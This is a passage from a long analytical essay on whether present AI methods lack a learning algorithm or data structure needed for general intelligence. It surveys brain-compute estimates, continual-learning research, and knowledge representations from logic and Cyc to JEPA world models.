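Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would use about 10^24 FLOP by age 30. Grok 4's training run took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times as much, and the New Carlisle data centre could do 10^24 FLOP in 12 minutes at full rated speed. At 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's main range, the brain's total would still be only a fifth of Grok 4's. Running the adult brain at 10^15 FLOP/s would take half the rated speed of one H100 chip.

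Laboratories therefore probably have enough raw processing power. Memory, and the speed of moving data in and out of it, could still limit them, since the brain stores information in the same synapses it computes with.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec predicted that cheap machines would have the computing power of the human brain in the 2020s. By his own measure he was about right, since Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, does about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s. But nobody knows what program would make it do the work of a brain.

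Cotra gave the lifetime sum only 5% of the weight in her forecast, partly because several companies could already have afforded such a run and none had produced transformative AI. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to help make future AI safe, answers in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021) that companies can't run an algorithm nobody has discovered. This is a fair reply, but it means the sum can't be used to predict when someone will discover the algorithm. The sum is also very rough, since the FLOP/s estimate spans four orders of magnitude, which puts the lifetime total anywhere from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP.

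### What evolution had already done

The lifetime estimate of 10^24 FLOP starts at birth, after evolution has already shaped the brain. If evolution's whole search counted as training, the total would be closer to Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP.

One reason not to count it all is that evolution could pass on what it found only through the genome, which in humans holds a few billion bits. Specifying which of 10^11 neurons each synapse connects to would take about 37 bits per synapse, or nearly 4 × 10^15 bits in total, about a million times what the genome can hold. Moravec contrasts this with insects, whose genomes have room to specify the connections of all 100,000 or so neurons. People must get most of their wiring from general growth rules and experience.

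However, as Levin search shows, finding even a short program can take a great deal of computation, and a program of a few billion bits is very long. Although the size of the genome shows that the brain's learning algorithm is compact compared with what an adult knows, the algorithm could still be hard for researchers to discover. They do have working brains to study, which evolution did not.

### A fairly simple core

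In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that LLMs lack an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and that developers compensate with huge amounts of compute and engineering. He thinks researchers will find this core, but hopes they won't until people know how to make the result safe.

His main evidence is the cortex, the folded outer part of the brain. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. Byrnes regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts from random settings and learns whatever it needs to. Neuroscientists have dozens of contradictory theories about what the layers do, and simulations based on them have no practical use so far. He makes the same argument about the whole brain for readers who doubt that the cortex is so uniform. The brain's design fits in the genome and had little time to change after our ancestors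 separated from those of chimpanzees, yet people have used their brains to develop farming, science and rockets, which had little to do with life on the savannah.

He expects the core to be able to learn a job without knowing it in advance. A person who wants to operate a new type of remote-controlled robot can get better at it within hours, without researchers having to adapt their brain to the task. His test for AGI is whether a system can write a business plan, start the company and build it up to a billion dollars of revenue a year with no human help.

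In his view, LLMs can't reach general intelligence because nearly all their power comes from imitating human text. Imitation takes them quickly to the level of existing human knowledge, but not obviously any further. He contrasts LLMs with children who grew up without a grammatical language and created one together, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. An LLM trained without any grammatical text would not start producing grammar.

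The contrast doesn't favour a general-purpose core in particular, because children might invent grammar using something specific to language that evolution gave them. The claim about imitation is also harder to defend now that laboratories train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards solutions whether or not a person would have written them. Human knowledge more plausibly limits models on problems where no program can check the answer.

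### One gaming computer

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 could run an AGI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. He assumed that people had known how to build such an AGI for about three years and had used the time to make it efficient.

Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's count but takes the lower figures for synapses and firing rates, and allows one FLOP per spike arriving at a synapse. He argues that simulating neurons is an inefficient way to run the brain's algorithm. For instance, some circuits of neurons produce a rhythm by passing a wave of activity around a loop. Simulating 30 neurons and all their connections would reproduce the rhythm, but so would one line of code that calculates a sine wave. Byrnes thinks such shortcuts might reduce the computation by a factor of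 100, though he doesn't justify the number. He concludes that 10^14 FLOP/s is a very conservative upper limit.

For comparison, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was then 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, for an AI held to what Byrnes considered a much lower standard.

Memory is a weaker part of Byrnes's estimate. He first thought an adult brain stored at most 10 gigabytes, which would fit in the 16 gigabytes he assumed the computer had. A reader then reminded him of Kim Peek, who was said to have memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, which might not fit, but kept his estimate at 75%. He also thought researchers might miss some principle that saves the brain several orders of magnitude of computation, but still succeed by using far more hardware.

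In *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that training would also need only about one gaming card. He expects it to take perhaps a couple of weeks once researchers have made it run in parallel. A single card would do about 10^20 FLOP in that time, one ten-thousandth of the lifetime sum. Either the algorithm would have to use far less computation than the brain, or training it in two weeks would require many cards. His estimates are hard to support because nobody has seen the algorithm.

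### Four objections to Byrnes

A much better method could exist even though nobody has found it, despite how much money they could make from it. Byrnes admits that such sudden breakthroughs are rare, but people took a long time to put wheels on suitcases. Nobody has won the million-dollar prize for proving the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but that doesn't mean the proof must be complicated. Researchers were confused for decades about how to reason about cause and effect, until Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework. These examples show that a simple idea can go undiscovered for a long time, but the brain is better evidence because it shows that a better method exists.

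A second objection is that LLMs will reach superintelligence before any rival method is ready. Byrnes doesn't believe they will, even with more reinforcement learning and better tools, but he says he won't argue for this in the essay. He expects events to settle the question quite soon. The rest of his case depends heavily on this point, so a reader who finds the recent record of LLMs impressive has little reason to change their mind.

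Others accept that a new method may come but see it as just another variety of machine learning. Byrnes answers that varieties can differ enormously. LSTMs and transformers already improve at different rates as they get more compute, so we can't use the scaling laws for transformers to predict how an algorithm that works like the cortex would scale. He is right, so those laws are no reason for pessimism about the new algorithm, but his argument doesn't give a reason for optimism either.

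Finally, LLMs might discover the new method themselves. Byrnes expects them to help as earlier software did, not to work as independent researchers. He adds that he wouldn't much care if he were wrong, because he is concerned with what happens after the discovery. But whether he is right matters a lot for the question about compute, because if an LLM could find the missing algorithm, present methods plus enough compute would indirectly be sufficient.

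### What Sutton and Sutskever would change

Sutton, whose essay *The Bitter Lesson* is popular with people who believe in scaling, thinks LLMs learn from the wrong source. They learn to predict what a person would write next, whereas he wants an agent that acts, observes what happens, and keeps learning from it for as long as it runs, with no separate training phase.

One mechanism for this is temporal-difference learning, which Sutton and Andrew Barto described mathematically in the 1980s. The agent estimates how much reward will follow from its present situation. After its next step it makes a new estimate, and it moves the old one slightly towards it:

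new V(s) = V(s) + α × [r + V(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the estimate for the old situation, V(s′) the estimate for the new one, r any reward received in between, and α the size of the adjustment. Suppose a chess player thinks a position gives a 60% chance of winning and, one move later, puts the chance at 40%. With α at 0.1, the estimate for the first position falls to 58%, so the player has learned something before the game ends. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* points out that scientists later found the same algorithm in the brain's dopamine system.

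So this part of the answer isn't missing. The difficulty is making a large network learn continually without losing what it already knows. For example, a simple network might multiply each of two inputs by a weight and add the results. If it has learned weights of 1 and 1, it correctly outputs 2 when both inputs are 1. Suppose it is then trained to output 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Because the second input is 0, only the first weight affects the output. Training raises that weight to 3, and the output for the old inputs becomes 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would give the correct output in both cases, but training on the new example alone never changes the second weight. Developers avoid this problem by mixing old and new examples, which is hard for a system that learns while in use.

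Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who helped start the era of scaling, now thinks it has ended. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, then said, as quoted in the publication Transformer, "So it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers."

Ilya Sutskever hasn't said publicly what his research has found. Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* (2026) reports that he is most interested in the mechanisms behind reasoning, learning and generalisation, and that his company, Safe Superintelligence, has kept its work almost completely secret. Nvidia invested $5 billion in the company in July 2026. Xataka takes this as a sign that the work is progressing, but Nvidia also makes the chips the company will use. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported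 speculation that the company's model updates its own weights as it reads, which would be a specific proposal if anyone confirmed it.

### A child's data and a model's

The best evidence that current learning algorithms lack something is how much data they need. A child who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard about 130 million by age 18. The language model Chinchilla was trained on roughly a trillion words, about 8,000 times as many.

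Children also take in a lot of data besides words. Moravec estimates that one retina makes ten million detections a second. At one bit per detection and 16 waking hours a day, that adds up to nearly 500 terabytes by age 18, about 80 times the size of Chinchilla's training text. But children born blind also learn to talk and reason, so intelligence can't depend on most of this data. Children can also retain very little of it. Byrnes notes that storing just 100 bits a second for 25 years would come to about 10 gigabytes, and even that rate seemed rather high to him.

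Driving shows a similar difference. A reporter for Transformer needed 50 hours of supervised practice to qualify for a licence in Florida, while Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles on the road and billions more in simulation. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the cars kept driving after they had become competent. A teenager has also spent years learning to see and move before starting to drive.

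Defenders of present methods reply that people had a head start too, because evolution did for us what pretraining does for a model. On this view, the fair comparison is between a newborn child and a pretrained model. The small size of the genome limits this argument. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 350 gigabytes, whereas the human genome holds less than one gigabyte. Evolution can't have passed on nearly as much knowledge as pretraining does, and it certainly passed on none about algebra or programming. It could have passed on a good way of learning, but in that case Byrnes is right that the models lack one.

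Another explanation, which Byrnes attributes to Carl Shulman, is that the brain is a very large network with little time to train. The ideal amount of training for a network of its size might be millions of years, far longer than early humans could live. A bigger network does learn more from the same data, so this could account for some of our efficiency, but the Chinchilla formula suggests that it doesn't account for most of it. The formula predicts that an infinitely large transformer that read a child's 130 million words once would have a loss of about 3.7, which means it would typically give the right token a probability of about 2%, compared with 14% for Chinchilla. The formula wasn't designed for such a small data set, and repeated reading would help, but the gap is large. Byrnes doubts that the formula applies to the cortex at all.

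A better reply is that models do learn quickly, but without changing their weights. An LLM can read the definition of an invented word in its prompt and use the word correctly straight away. In effect, slow training has produced a second, much faster learning algorithm inside the network, as slow evolution produced the brain's. If this fast learning could continue for months, the supposedly missing algorithm might already exist. At present it works only on what is in the prompt, and the model starts afresh with each new prompt unless notes have been saved from earlier ones.

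### Learning after release

Developers have practical reasons to keep a model's weights fixed. One set of weights can serve millions of users, who may not want the model to learn from their data. Fixed weights also make safety testing easier, since a model that keeps learning might later work out something it failed to understand during a test. Mark Girolami, a co-founder of the start-up Devotion AI Labs, therefore sees the lack of continual learning mainly as a result of how companies design and deploy AI, not necessarily as a fundamental limit of the architecture. According to Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026), his company is developing a separate model that learns how an organisation works and uses this to improve the prompts sent to a larger one. Girolami has a commercial interest in this approach, but it would at least allow a system to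 learn about one organisation without changing the weights that other users share.

It is difficult to measure whether saved experience helps, because a stronger model may do better on every task without learning anything from the earlier ones. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving each of six subject areas a hidden structure that no model could know from pretraining, so a system can improve only by working out the structure from its own experience. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) has agents complete two basic tasks before a related advanced one, and compares the result with attempting the advanced task without that preparation. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tracks whether what an agent keeps from one machine-learning research project changes where it starts and what it tries in the next.

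*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests eleven versions of leading models on a long series of office-style tasks. The weights stay frozen throughout, so the surrounding software has to store anything the models learn.

Other researchers have tried changing the weights. A team at Georgia Tech made up elections, typhoons and football tournaments set between 2030 and 2035, so that no model could already know the answers. Their method, Synapse, has one language model write news articles and practice questions about these events, then trains another model on them. Inc. Russia reports that Google's Gemma 3 afterwards answered 79% of the questions correctly, compared with 54% for one of the best alternative methods. The updated models were sometimes worse at recalling exact figures, such as a hurricane's wind speed, for which looking up the answer in a database worked better. The team has not yet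 tested whether Synapse can keep a model continually up to date with real news.

In November 2026 Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues went further and let a model edit its own weights without any training. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), they gave a model with 27 billion weights a set of marked mathematics problems and up to 20 chances to test an edit. Its best edit raised its score on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. In five of the eight reported sessions with this set-up, the model withdrew its edit, and three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves. A group at MIT had just obtained a much bigger gain by having GPT-6 Astra edit a small model. Changing only 0.016% of the small model's weights raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%.

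These results suggest that a few well-chosen changes can improve a network without the usual long training. By late November, nobody had independently replicated the Illinois-led work, which covered only mathematics and one family of models. Each session also started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate from one session to the next.

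## The view that the right data structures are still missing

Even a better learning algorithm would need a data structure to hold what it learned. Programmers know how to search a tree of chess moves or a list of candidate programs, and they can estimate how long the search will take. They know much less about what to search through when the subject is a kitchen or an economy. People who hold this view think AI research is well past Shannon's 1950 account of computer chess in search, but that in abstract knowledge it is still where Poe was in 1836, before anyone knew how a machine could play chess. In their view, nobody can specify what form to store such knowledge in, or how a machine would build and navigate the store. Some of them expect researchers to design the structure, while others expect a network to learn it once it has the right architecture.

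### Percepts and concepts

Constantin (2017) argued in *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet* that deep learning handled percepts but not concepts. A percept is a cluster of data points that are similar by some numerical measure, such as all the pictures whose pixels are close to those of a given stick figure. A concept, such as "man", has to still apply when the raw data changes. If a new camera takes pictures of 128 × 128 pixels instead of 64 × 64, a rule about 4,096 particular pixels no longer applies, even though the men being photographed haven't changed.

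She thought machines would need concepts to reason with "all" and "there exists". After seeing 999 men die, a statistical learner can predict that the thousandth will die too. But "All men are mortal" also covers men nobody has seen, and giving that statement a probability requires first deciding what counts as a man. Nobody knew a consistent, general way to assign probabilities to such statements. Since a neural network is roughly a simplified probabilistic model, she concluded that nobody knew how to do this with neural networks either.

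That step is weak, because training can find a method that no programmer knows how to write. Constantin anticipated this reply and thought it relied on luck. A robot learning to move around a room would have to form the concepts of chairs and tables without help, along with general claims like "objects fall down when dropped". Image recognition did not need such luck, because its designers already knew that natural images are mostly smooth and used convolution to exploit this.

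In mathematics, at least, AI has done better than Constantin expected. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who also thinks present methods are not enough, grants that AI can win the International Mathematical Olympiad (LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, a set of lecture slides). Olympiad proofs are full of "for all" and "there exists". Constantin had allowed for both minor and major advances and counted the LSTM as minor, so the transformer, which appeared four months after her essay, would presumably be among the advances she allowed for. She also admitted that she didn't know what concepts are, having decided that her earlier attempts to describe them had described high-level percepts instead. Without a test to tell the two apart, a sceptic can say that any new success involves only percepts.

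### What the store would have to do

For example, a cat might push a glass of water off a kitchen table and break it on the tiles. When Meta released V-JEPA, a model that learns from video, it pointed out that even an infant or a cat can learn that things fall by knocking them off a table. A person who hears the crash from the next room knows much more than that.

| Requirement | Why the kitchen needs it |
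|---|---|
| Objects and relations | A glass on a table differs from a table on a glass, and two identical glasses are still two |
| Reusable parts | What is true of falling glasses is mostly true of falling plates |
| Several levels of detail | "It broke" is enough for a shopping list, but bare feet need the position of each shard |
| Cause and counterfactual | Would it have survived on carpet? |
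| Uncertainty | The crash might have been a plate |
| Retrieval of what is relevant | Shoes and a broom should come to mind, but not the history of glassmaking |
| Cheap revision | If the glass turns out to be plastic, several conclusions have to change at once |

Reusable parts are harder to identify than they seem. *Strong AI Requires Autonomous Building of Composable Models*, published in The Gradient, uses falling as an example. A falling object keeps going until it hits something, and if the object stays there, that thing supports it. A roof blocks rain but doesn't really support it, because the rain slides off. The essay also argues that no single catalogue of the world's contents would be enough. Petrol is a fuel, a cause of climate change and something to tax, and nobody can list in advance every purpose for which a machine might need to classify it.

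A machine that stores the right things also has to be able to use them quickly. A paper phone book contains every number in a town, but it is sorted by name, so to find out whose number you have written down, you have to read through the whole book. The machine has to build its store from experience, index it, move between levels of detail, and revise it. These four operations are algorithms, but the data structure determines how long each one takes.

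### Logical statements and frames

The traditional approach is to write the knowledge down as rules. One rule might be that anything pushed off its support falls unless something else holds it, and another that any fragile object breaks when it falls on a hard floor. Given that the glass is fragile and the tiles are hard, a program can derive that the glass breaks and print every step. The same rules work for a plate that nobody has mentioned before.

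In 1974 Marvin Minsky proposed grouping such facts into frames, records with slots and default values. The frame for a drinking glass might contain "fragile: yes", which the frame for a plastic tumbler would override. Someone who learns that this glass is plastic only has to edit one line.

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, which is unrelated to Minsky's frames, in 1969. A logical program can conclude only what follows from its statements, so it can't conclude that a table is still brown after a glass falls unless some statement implies that falling glasses don't change the colour of tables. With 1,000 kinds of action and 10,000 facts that an action might affect, a programmer might need ten million statements, nearly all of them to specify that a particular action doesn't change a particular fact.

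Raymond Reiter's 1991 solution to the frame problem needs only about one rule for each kind of fact. For example, a glass is broken after an action if the action broke it, or if it was already broken and the action didn't mend it. This works as long as the programmer can list everything that might break a glass. In a broader version of the problem, a machine with millions of beliefs has to pick out the few it should reconsider after each event, without checking them all.

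Cyc is the largest attempt to write down common sense. Douglas Lenat began it in 1984 and estimated in 1986 that it would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 2017 it contained about 24.5 million statements and had taken well over 1,000 person-years, much of that spent writing statements by hand. The 24.5 million includes plain facts as well as rules, so it isn't quite comparable with the 250,000, but Lenat's estimate was clearly far too low. The Gradient essay concludes more generally that intelligent behaviour requires more models than people can program in.

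Reasoning with the statements also takes a lot of computation. In a language with "all" and "there exists", no program can determine in every case whether a conclusion follows. Even for simple true-or-false statements, the worst-case time of known methods grows exponentially with the number of statements. Cyc's engineers therefore divided the stored statements into separate contexts and wrote many special-purpose reasoning programs.

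### Causal networks

The rule that fragile objects break on hard floors has exceptions, since some glasses survive. A Bayesian network can express such exceptions as probabilities. It has a node for each variable, arrows from causes to their effects, and a table at each node giving the variable's probabilities for every combination of its direct causes' values. Thirty yes-or-no variables have about a billion combinations of values, but if none has more than three direct causes, 240 numbers are enough to determine the probability of every combination.

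*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) sets out three levels of causal question from Judea Pearl: association, intervention and counterfactual. Suppose a glass falls on 1% of evenings, always leaves a puddle, and breaks 80% of the time. On 1% of the other evenings, there is a puddle for some other reason. With no other information, the chance of a broken glass on a given evening is 0.8%. Seeing a puddle raises it to 40%, which is an association. Pouring water on the floor yourself leaves it at 0.8%, because intervening removes the causal link from the fall to the puddle. A system that stored only correlations could not distinguish these two cases.

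A counterfactual needs still more information. Suppose 80% of glasses break on tiles and 20% on carpet, and one glass has just broken on tiles. If the glasses that break on carpet are the weakest ones, which would also break on tiles, this glass would have had a 25% chance of breaking on carpet. If breaking depends only on how a glass lands, and each landing is independent, the chance is 20%. The probability tables are the same in both cases, so the network also needs a rule for how each outcome comes about.

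Calculating the answers can be slow. In a simple chain of causes, a program can deal with one variable at a time. Where many variables affect one another, it must consider combinations of their values, and 100 yes-or-no variables have about 10^30 combinations. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard, so a method that was fast on every network would also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. In the worst case, even approximating the answers with guaranteed accuracy is NP-hard.

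People usually choose the variables. The Gradient essay illustrates this with the equation 3x + 4 = y, which is easy to use once somebody has decided what x and y stand for. A program can then try to learn the arrows between the variables from data, but there are about 4 × 10^18 ways to draw arrows without loops among ten variables, and observation alone often can't show which way an arrow points. A second glass would also need its own variables.

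### Probabilistic programs

A program that makes random choices doesn't need a fixed list of variables. In the kitchen, it could randomly choose the number of glasses and the position and strength of each, then move the cat's paw and apply the laws of physics. A glass that falls from a table 75 centimetres high hits the floor after 0.39 seconds, at 3.8 metres a second. The program compares the impact with the strength of the glass and the hardness of the floor. If the glass breaks in 800 runs out of 1,000, the program estimates an 80% chance of breakage. It can also repeat a run with the same random draws but with carpet on the floor, which answers the counterfactual question that the tables did not.

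Constantin quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that a machine isn't told which objects exist and has to infer them from pixels. A probabilistic program can in principle do this by working back from an image to the scenes that might have produced it.

Brenden Lake, Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues showed in 2015 that the approach works for handwriting. Their system treated each character as a short program for moving a pen. After seeing one example of an unfamiliar character, it had to find another example of it among 20 candidates. It was wrong 3.3% of the time, while people were wrong 4.5% of the time. This is excellent sample efficiency, but the researchers had built in the idea that characters consist of strokes, and had given the system recordings of people drawing.

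Working backward from the evidence takes the most computation. The simplest method runs the program many times and discards every run that disagrees with the evidence. If there are ten independent clues and each fits a tenth of the runs, only one run in ten billion fits them all. Better methods make more informed guesses, but none is fast for every program. If the machine also has to write the program, Levin's factor of 2^ℓ applies again unless something guides the search, as neural networks do in some program-writing systems.

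### Graph stores

A graph store is meant to help select the relevant information, so that finding out about one glass doesn't require simulating a whole house. It keeps entries as nodes and the relations between them as links. OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that Ben Goertzel started, uses a hypergraph, in which one link can join any number of nodes. For example, a single link can record that the cat, the glass and the table were all part of the same accident. OpenCog can also give each entry a degree of belief and a score for its current importance.

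Adding a fact or following a link takes little computation, but linked entries may not be relevant. If every entry has 20 links, five steps from "glass" could lead to 3.2 million entries, including sand, Venice and the price of windows.

*The Prop-room and Stage Cognitive Architecture*, an untested design from an online forum, deals with this with two hypergraphs. The prop-room is a very large store of general knowledge, and the stage is a small model of the current scene. When the agent recognises a glass, it copies the entry from the prop-room to the stage with only as much detail as its current goal requires. If nothing matches what it sees, it creates a new entry. It also merges similar entries, so the prop-room has one prototype of a tree instead of an entry for each type.

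The author doesn't strongly expect the design to work, and points out a problem with its levels of detail. Sometimes a person needs only a rough idea of an object plus one small detail, such as a chip in the rim of a glass, and a hierarchy running from coarse to fine has no obvious place for that combination. The proposal describes the required operations unusually clearly but doesn't say how the agent would learn to perform them. A graph store also mainly holds information, so the agent would still need another source for the rules about falling.

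### Learned vectors

LeCun wants a network to learn the representation itself from raw observations. In 2022 he proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder E turns what a camera sees into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A predictor F takes that vector and an action, and predicts the vector for what the camera will see next. If x is the present observation, a the action and y the next observation, training tries to reduce

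error = ‖F(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted numbers and the actual ones. A model that generates video has to predict every pixel of every shard. A JEPA can leave the shards out of its vector and predict only that there will be broken glass on the floor. For this reason, LeCun thinks that a world model should not be a simulator or a video generator.

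The prediction error is zero if the encoder outputs the same vector for every input, but that vector carries no information about the input. Developers have several ways to prevent this collapse. One of them, SIGReg, pushes the vectors to spread out evenly in all directions, in the bell-shaped pattern of a Gaussian distribution.

To act, the system encodes a picture of its goal, such as the glass standing in the sink, and searches for the actions whose predicted outcome comes closest to it. In a standard hierarchical version, the search starts with 25 to 800 action sequences at each level and improves them over 30 to 90 rounds, according to *WARP-JEPA* (2026).

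This design has trouble with uncertainty. When training minimizes squared error, the best single prediction is the average of the possible outcomes. If the glass breaks 80% of the time, the predicted vector lies four-fifths of the way from "intact" to "broken", so it may not match any real state of a glass. LeCun's slides show one remedy, an extra input that selects among the possible outcomes.

| Form of storage | Easy | Costly | Who or what writes it |
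|---|---|---|---|
| Logical statements and frames | General rules, explanations, editing one fact | Exceptions, listing what stays the same, long derivations | Mostly people |
| Causal network | Uncertainty, effects of interventions | Exact inference, new objects | People choose the variables, and data can supply the probabilities and some arrows |
| Probabilistic program | Counterfactuals, any number of objects, reusable routines | Working back from evidence, finding the program | Mostly people, with some learning |
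| Graph store | Adding facts, following relations | Judging relevance | People, other programs or a learning system |
| Learned vectors | Raw images and sound, similarity, fast prediction | Inspecting or changing a single fact | Training |

### A four-year-old's data

LeCun's main argument for learning from video is that a young child receives more data through the eyes than a language model receives from text. A typical LLM trains on about 3 × 10^13 tokens of three bytes each, or 0.9 × 10^14 bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the two million fibres of the optic nerves each carry about a byte a second, the child has received 1.1 × 10^14 bytes by sight.

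The two totals are close, but a byte of text probably contains much more worth learning than a byte of visual data. People wrote the text to convey something, while one moment of vision is nearly the same as the next.

The calculation also poses a problem for LeCun's case, because sensory data is plentiful. He notes that people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every 30 minutes. His former colleagues at Meta trained V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, on a million hours of video, about 60 times what the four-year-old has seen. Yet LeCun observes that any ten-year-old can clear a dinner table without practice and that no robot can come close to doing this. Something other than the amount of video must be missing, perhaps experience of acting, a better learning algorithm or a better data structure.

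LeCun also argues that an agent built on an LLM goes directly from a situation to an action, without being able to imagine the result. This overstates the limits of current models, which can write out what would happen if they left a glass near the edge of a table and then choose a different action. Whether those sentences come from a world model is a separate question. LeCun rejects the term AGI because he considers human intelligence highly specialised. He instead judges a system by whether it can do new tasks with little or no training.

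### What AMI Labs has shown

LeCun left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers language models a dead end. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in seed funding. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said the project "starts with fundamental research" and could not release a product in three months (Financial Express, *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*).

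Its most relevant result so far is *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which stacks several JEPAs to plan at different levels of detail. Each level has its own vectors and uses time steps twice as long as those of the level below. The top level plans towards the goal in a few long steps, and its predictions become subgoals for the level beneath. LeCun's slides illustrate the idea with a trip from New York to Paris, in which getting to the airport breaks down into going down to the street and finding a taxi.

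In one test, a simulated four-legged "ant" had to cross a maze. A single-level JEPA succeeded 18% of the time, while a three-level one succeeded 73% of the time and used less compute for planning. Both the separate vectors for each level and the staged search contributed to this improvement. A system with several time scales but one shared set of vectors did a little over half as well as H-JEPA, and scoring plans in the most abstract vectors without splitting the search into stages succeeded only 22% of the time.

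The researchers trained small networks to recover facts from each level's vectors. The position of the ant's legs was harder to recover at higher levels, while the ant's place in the maze remained easy to recover, even though nobody had specified what the higher levels should leave out. This is a modest but real case of a machine building its own levels of abstraction, which none of the hand-written structures does.

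But it depends on training that encourages each level to keep what it can predict over its own time span and drop the rest, which won't always be the right choice. In the kitchen, a high level might drop whether the glass will break because that is hard to predict. The abstraction also didn't appear in the two simulated manipulation tasks, where no part of the scene changed much faster than the rest. In one of them, pushing a T-shaped block, the three-level system planned poorly, probably because the recordings were too short to train it.

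Better planning results followed within days. In *LeWAM*, Balestriero (2026) trained a JEPA to propose actions as well as predict their effects. The success rate rose from 28.6% for earlier JEPAs to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks.

Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes a proof by LeCun and two colleagues that a JEPA with SIGReg can recover the true variables behind its observations, such as an object's position and speed, up to a rotation. The guarantee requires that the variables follow a Gaussian distribution and that the data cover the possibilities evenly. In a test with a simulated two-jointed arm, the model recovered the joint angles from evenly spread data with an R² of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect. When the data came from an arm pursuing a goal, R² never exceeded 0.5. Children and cats also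 mostly pursue goals, so either they explore more evenly than that arm did or they learn in some other way.

These world models are still difficult to revise. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026) note in *AdaJEPA* that developers usually freeze them after training, so plans can fail when conditions change and the predictions become inaccurate. Their version adapts while it acts. This could help a robot adjust to a heavier glass, but changing one fact because somebody has mentioned it is a different operation.

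The largest JEPA predictor comes from Meta, although French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) presents it as AMI's work. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors of up to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot, and found that prediction error fell smoothly as compute increased. Models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after picking something up, while smaller ones often dropped the object.

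That result gives some support to both sides. More compute made the robots better at holding on to things, as proponents of scaling would expect. But the predictor worked on vectors from an encoder that the team had chosen and frozen. Performance scaled predictably with the encoder V-JEPA 2.1 but not with its predecessor, V-JEPA 2, so the form of the representation seems to have determined whether extra compute was useful.

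### Whether learned vectors already meet the requirements

Defenders of present methods can accept the whole list of requirements and reply that trained networks already meet most of them, in a form that people find hard to read. A vector can store relations, such as which of two objects is on top. Suppose "glass" is (1, 0) and "table" is (0, 1). If the first two numbers describe the upper object and the last two the lower one, a glass on a table is (1, 0, 0, 1) and a table on a glass is (0, 1, 1, 0). Adding the two vectors instead would lose the order, because the sum is (1, 1) in both cases. Paul Smolensky described a general method of storing relations in this way in 1990, and networks could learn others in training.

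A transformer keeps at least one vector for every token in its prompt, rather than fitting everything into one, so its working store grows with the text. It also learns to retrieve what is relevant. At each position, the network computes a query and compares it with a key at every position it can draw on. Suppose it is processing the word "broke", and the match scores are 3 for "glass", 1 for "table" and 0 for "cat". It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives weights of 84%, 11% and 4%. The next layer works mostly with information about the glass. Training adjusts the queries and keys, so nobody has to write rules about relevance.

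Oh calls this kind of knowledge an implicit world model. An explicit world model, such as a JEPA's predictor, can be run forward by a program on demand. Researchers who look inside trained networks have found evidence of implicit world models, though how complete they are is disputed.

The reply is weakest on revision. If the prompt says that the glass is plastic, an LLM will usually change its other conclusions to match, but it is hard to make the correction last, as with anything an LLM learns after release. An LLM can get around this by keeping notes or a database, or by writing a simulation of the fall and running it. It would then be using the older structures, with a network doing the writing that took Cyc's staff over a thousand person-years. In that case, the right structures already existed, and the field lacked only something to build and maintain them.

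LeCun's own recent work suggests that the data structure may matter less than how a network learns what to put in it. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, studied when a text model and an image model, trained separately, will represent the world in the same way. They compared each caption's ten nearest neighbours in a text model with the ten nearest neighbours of its image in a vision model. On average, about 1.5 of the ten matched for a language model with 72 billion parameters, and about 1.8 matched for a text JEPA with only 109 million. Chance would give about 0.1.

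The small model had learned by matching different descriptions of the same scene, and the large one by predicting the next token. When Balestriero and LeCun kept the texts and the encoder the same, matching descriptions still gave the best alignment in nearly every comparison. Their theory doesn't cover models that predict the effects of actions, so it doesn't show what a robot needs in a kitchen. But the data structure in these comparisons was always a vector, and the improvement came from changing the training objective.

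## The view that no learning algorithm could suffice

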